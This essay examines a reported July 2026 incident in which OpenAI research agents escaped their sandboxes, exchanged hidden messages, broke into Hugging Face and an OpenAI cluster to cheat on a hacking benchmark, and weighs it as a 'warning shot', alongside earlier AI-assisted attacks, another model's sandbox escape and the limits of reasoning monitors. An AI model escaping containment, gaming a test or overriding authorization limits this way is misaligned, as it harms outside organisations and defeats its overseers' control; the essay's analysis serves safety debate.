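In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The models worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet, and they had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

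OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running mainly on an internal research model found previously unknown flaws in the software that supplied their sandboxes with code packages. The agents used this software to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

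Most of these agents had already got the correct answers by cheating. They had read about the test online and believed that a correct answer would not be enough, although OpenAI's version did not check how they found their answers. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still had a goal to reach. Others looked at the messages, concluded that the group was doing something unethical, and did not take part.

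In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander lists mitigating factors, such as that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual guardrails. He still considers the incident a clear case of misalignment, because the agents did what OpenAI had told them to, but by means it did not intend. He says misalignment was always going to work like that.

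Before the July incident, a participant in a 2024 discussion, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, had said roughly what would count. The model would have to clearly subvert security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. Insecure code would not be enough, nor would a model that talked about escaping after someone had prodded it. The July agents subverted security measures without being told to, but they broke out of their sandboxes because it helped them cheat on a test. The incident met most of the standard, though a strict judge could say it failed because escape was not the agents' goal.

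Gradualists deserve some credit here, because they predicted that a serious failure would occur while people could still stop it, and one did. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that some forerunner of a disaster would not surprise him, so the incident hardly counts against him. But it fits badly with his picture of an AI that waits because it fears discovery, because the July agents left written messages where OpenAI could later read them. Those agents were trying to pass a test and had no apparent plan to take power, so we still don't know how an AI with such a plan would behave.

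Anthropic and Meta soon also reported hacking by their own models, and by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026).

### Who recognised it, and when

OpenAI's staff were slow to see what was happening. The first agent left a message on 12 May. In late May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet use and an agent exchanging messages, but the people who later dealt with the consequences did not know how much this mattered. When the agents' activity crashed the package software on 4 July, the security team removed exposed passwords, blocked one known route of attack and rebuilt the software, which unintentionally erased the messages. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The alert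 that led to their discovery came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

This differs slightly from what Yudkowsky predicted, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have praised the agents for being good. But a team that treats misaligned agents' activity as an ordinary security fault has missed the warning just as completely. Hugging Face had detected the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

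Public recognition came faster. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 3 August fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. In September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", which suggests that at least some politicians saw a danger from AI itself as well as from criminals who use it.

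Earlier events had got much less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several from the previous nine months:

- A Chinese state hacking group used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks.
- An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- During a breach of a Mexican water utility, Claude picked out the systems that control the physical equipment, though the attackers had not set out to reach them.
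- Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its sandbox and posted on public web pages, which nobody had asked it to do.
- A criminal operation called JadePuffer appears to have automated its ransomware attacks from start to finish.

Littlewood and Strigini's rule for software also applies to a run of failures. If people have wasted all *n* warnings so far, the chance that they will use the next one is 1/(*n* + 2), or one in seven after five warnings. However, in most of the five, criminals or spies used AI much as they meant to, so those were warnings about misuse. If we count only Mythos Preview's escape, the chance is one in three. A sceptic and a gradualist could therefore have looked at the same nine months and had quite different expectations by July.

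The essay suggests that the July incident had more effect partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance. Only a few specialist outlets mentioned JadePuffer, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview's escape deep inside a 244-page document. If this is right, recognizing a warning shot depends heavily on companies that may lose money by publicizing their own failures. Alexander raises the possibility that OpenAI confessed only because investigators were about to find out.

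Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. This is evidence that insiders recognise a danger, although two dozen people may not be typical of the thousands who work there.

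In 2022, a prediction market set up by a reader of Soares's post put the chance at 7% that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. If the July incident is such an event, a forecaster who gave 7% scored nearly four bits worse than one who had been certain it would happen. But Mills's sources were reacting to recent leaps in ability as well as to accidents, so it is hard to say how much of the alarm the July incident caused.

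### What people did about it

OpenAI's response was quick and specific. It locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models and moved staff to security and alignment. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI paused training a second time in September (Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*).

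There is reasonable evidence that these measures make a repeat less likely. When OpenAI ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It is much less clear whether the measures make a takeover less likely, because they depend partly on monitoring models' written reasoning, and AISI has found that such monitoring is becoming less reliable.

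In 2022, a reader of Soares's post imagined that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in government policy. OpenAI's pauses look a lot like that scenario. They could also fit Soares's view, since his defender explained that Soares put more hope in companies than in governments.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask to slow down now. The letter is therefore evidence of recognition and, at most, of preparation for a response. Neither side had said in advance that such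 a letter would count.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September, when he called for developers to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He still regards a halt or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

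Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. So although the delay appears to lower the risk, by his account it is not an example of a usable warning shot. It suggests that companies can sometimes slow down without one.

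Governments have mostly responded by asking questions and obtaining promises. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), though given the timing, they may well have been working on it already. In late September, six American companies signed a White House accord on safety, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). At the Senate hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand the lead to China (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A warning could even raise the risk if it convinced a government that it had to build the most powerful AI before its rivals did.

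Soares's prediction about governments has held up so far, but it has been tested for less than five months. One of his readers pointed out that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to get a significant law passed. If AI leaves that much time, it is too early to judge the prediction. If it doesn't, the sceptics are probably right about governments, even if every politician understood the warning.

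### How each side can avoid losing

If a warning leads to no useful action, gradualists can say that it was not a real warning, and if people do act, sceptics can say that it was not a real response. Either side may be right in a particular case, but neither view can be proved wrong if its supporters decide what counts as a real warning or response only after the event.

People already have several grounds for calling the July incident a false alarm. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that the breach was real but argues that OpenAI turned it into an advertisement for how powerful its models are. Alexander mentions Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a rogue AI that has left its developer's servers and is trying to evade human control. The July incident was misbehaviour. The distinction is sensible and would make a good test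 for the next incident if people adopted it now.

The response is just as easy to dismiss. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If it took five years, Anthropic's six weeks would be about 2% of the time needed. Lifland may well be right, and he has at least said what he would accept. But a gradualist who counts every letter and hearing as a response will find one after almost any incident.

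Both sides could prevent this by agreeing on the wording before the next event. For example:

> If a company confirms before 2029 that its AI system broke into another organisation's computers without a person directing it, then within 180 days either a national government will bring into force a binding power to halt AI training, or two of the three largest American developers will halt their own training for at least 90 days and cite the break-in as their reason.

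The deadline for the July incident, measured from OpenAI's disclosure, would be 17 January 2027. Anthropic's delay would not count towards meeting it, because Amodei did not attribute the delay to an incident. But nobody made this forecast before July, so only a future incident can test it fairly.

Suppose a gradualist gave such a forecast a 60% chance of coming true after the next break-in, and a sceptic gave it 10%. If it came true, the result would favour the gradualist by six to one, and if it didn't, the result would favour the sceptic by a little over two to one. Either could lose, and they would know which within months.

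The forecast covers only what people do, so it would need a second forecast about whether their response worked. One candidate is that no model at least as capable as the last one will break into outside systems during the following year. A year with no detected break-ins would be good evidence that developers had fixed this particular fault, but weaker evidence about takeover, because a model that had learned to hide its break-ins would produce the same result.
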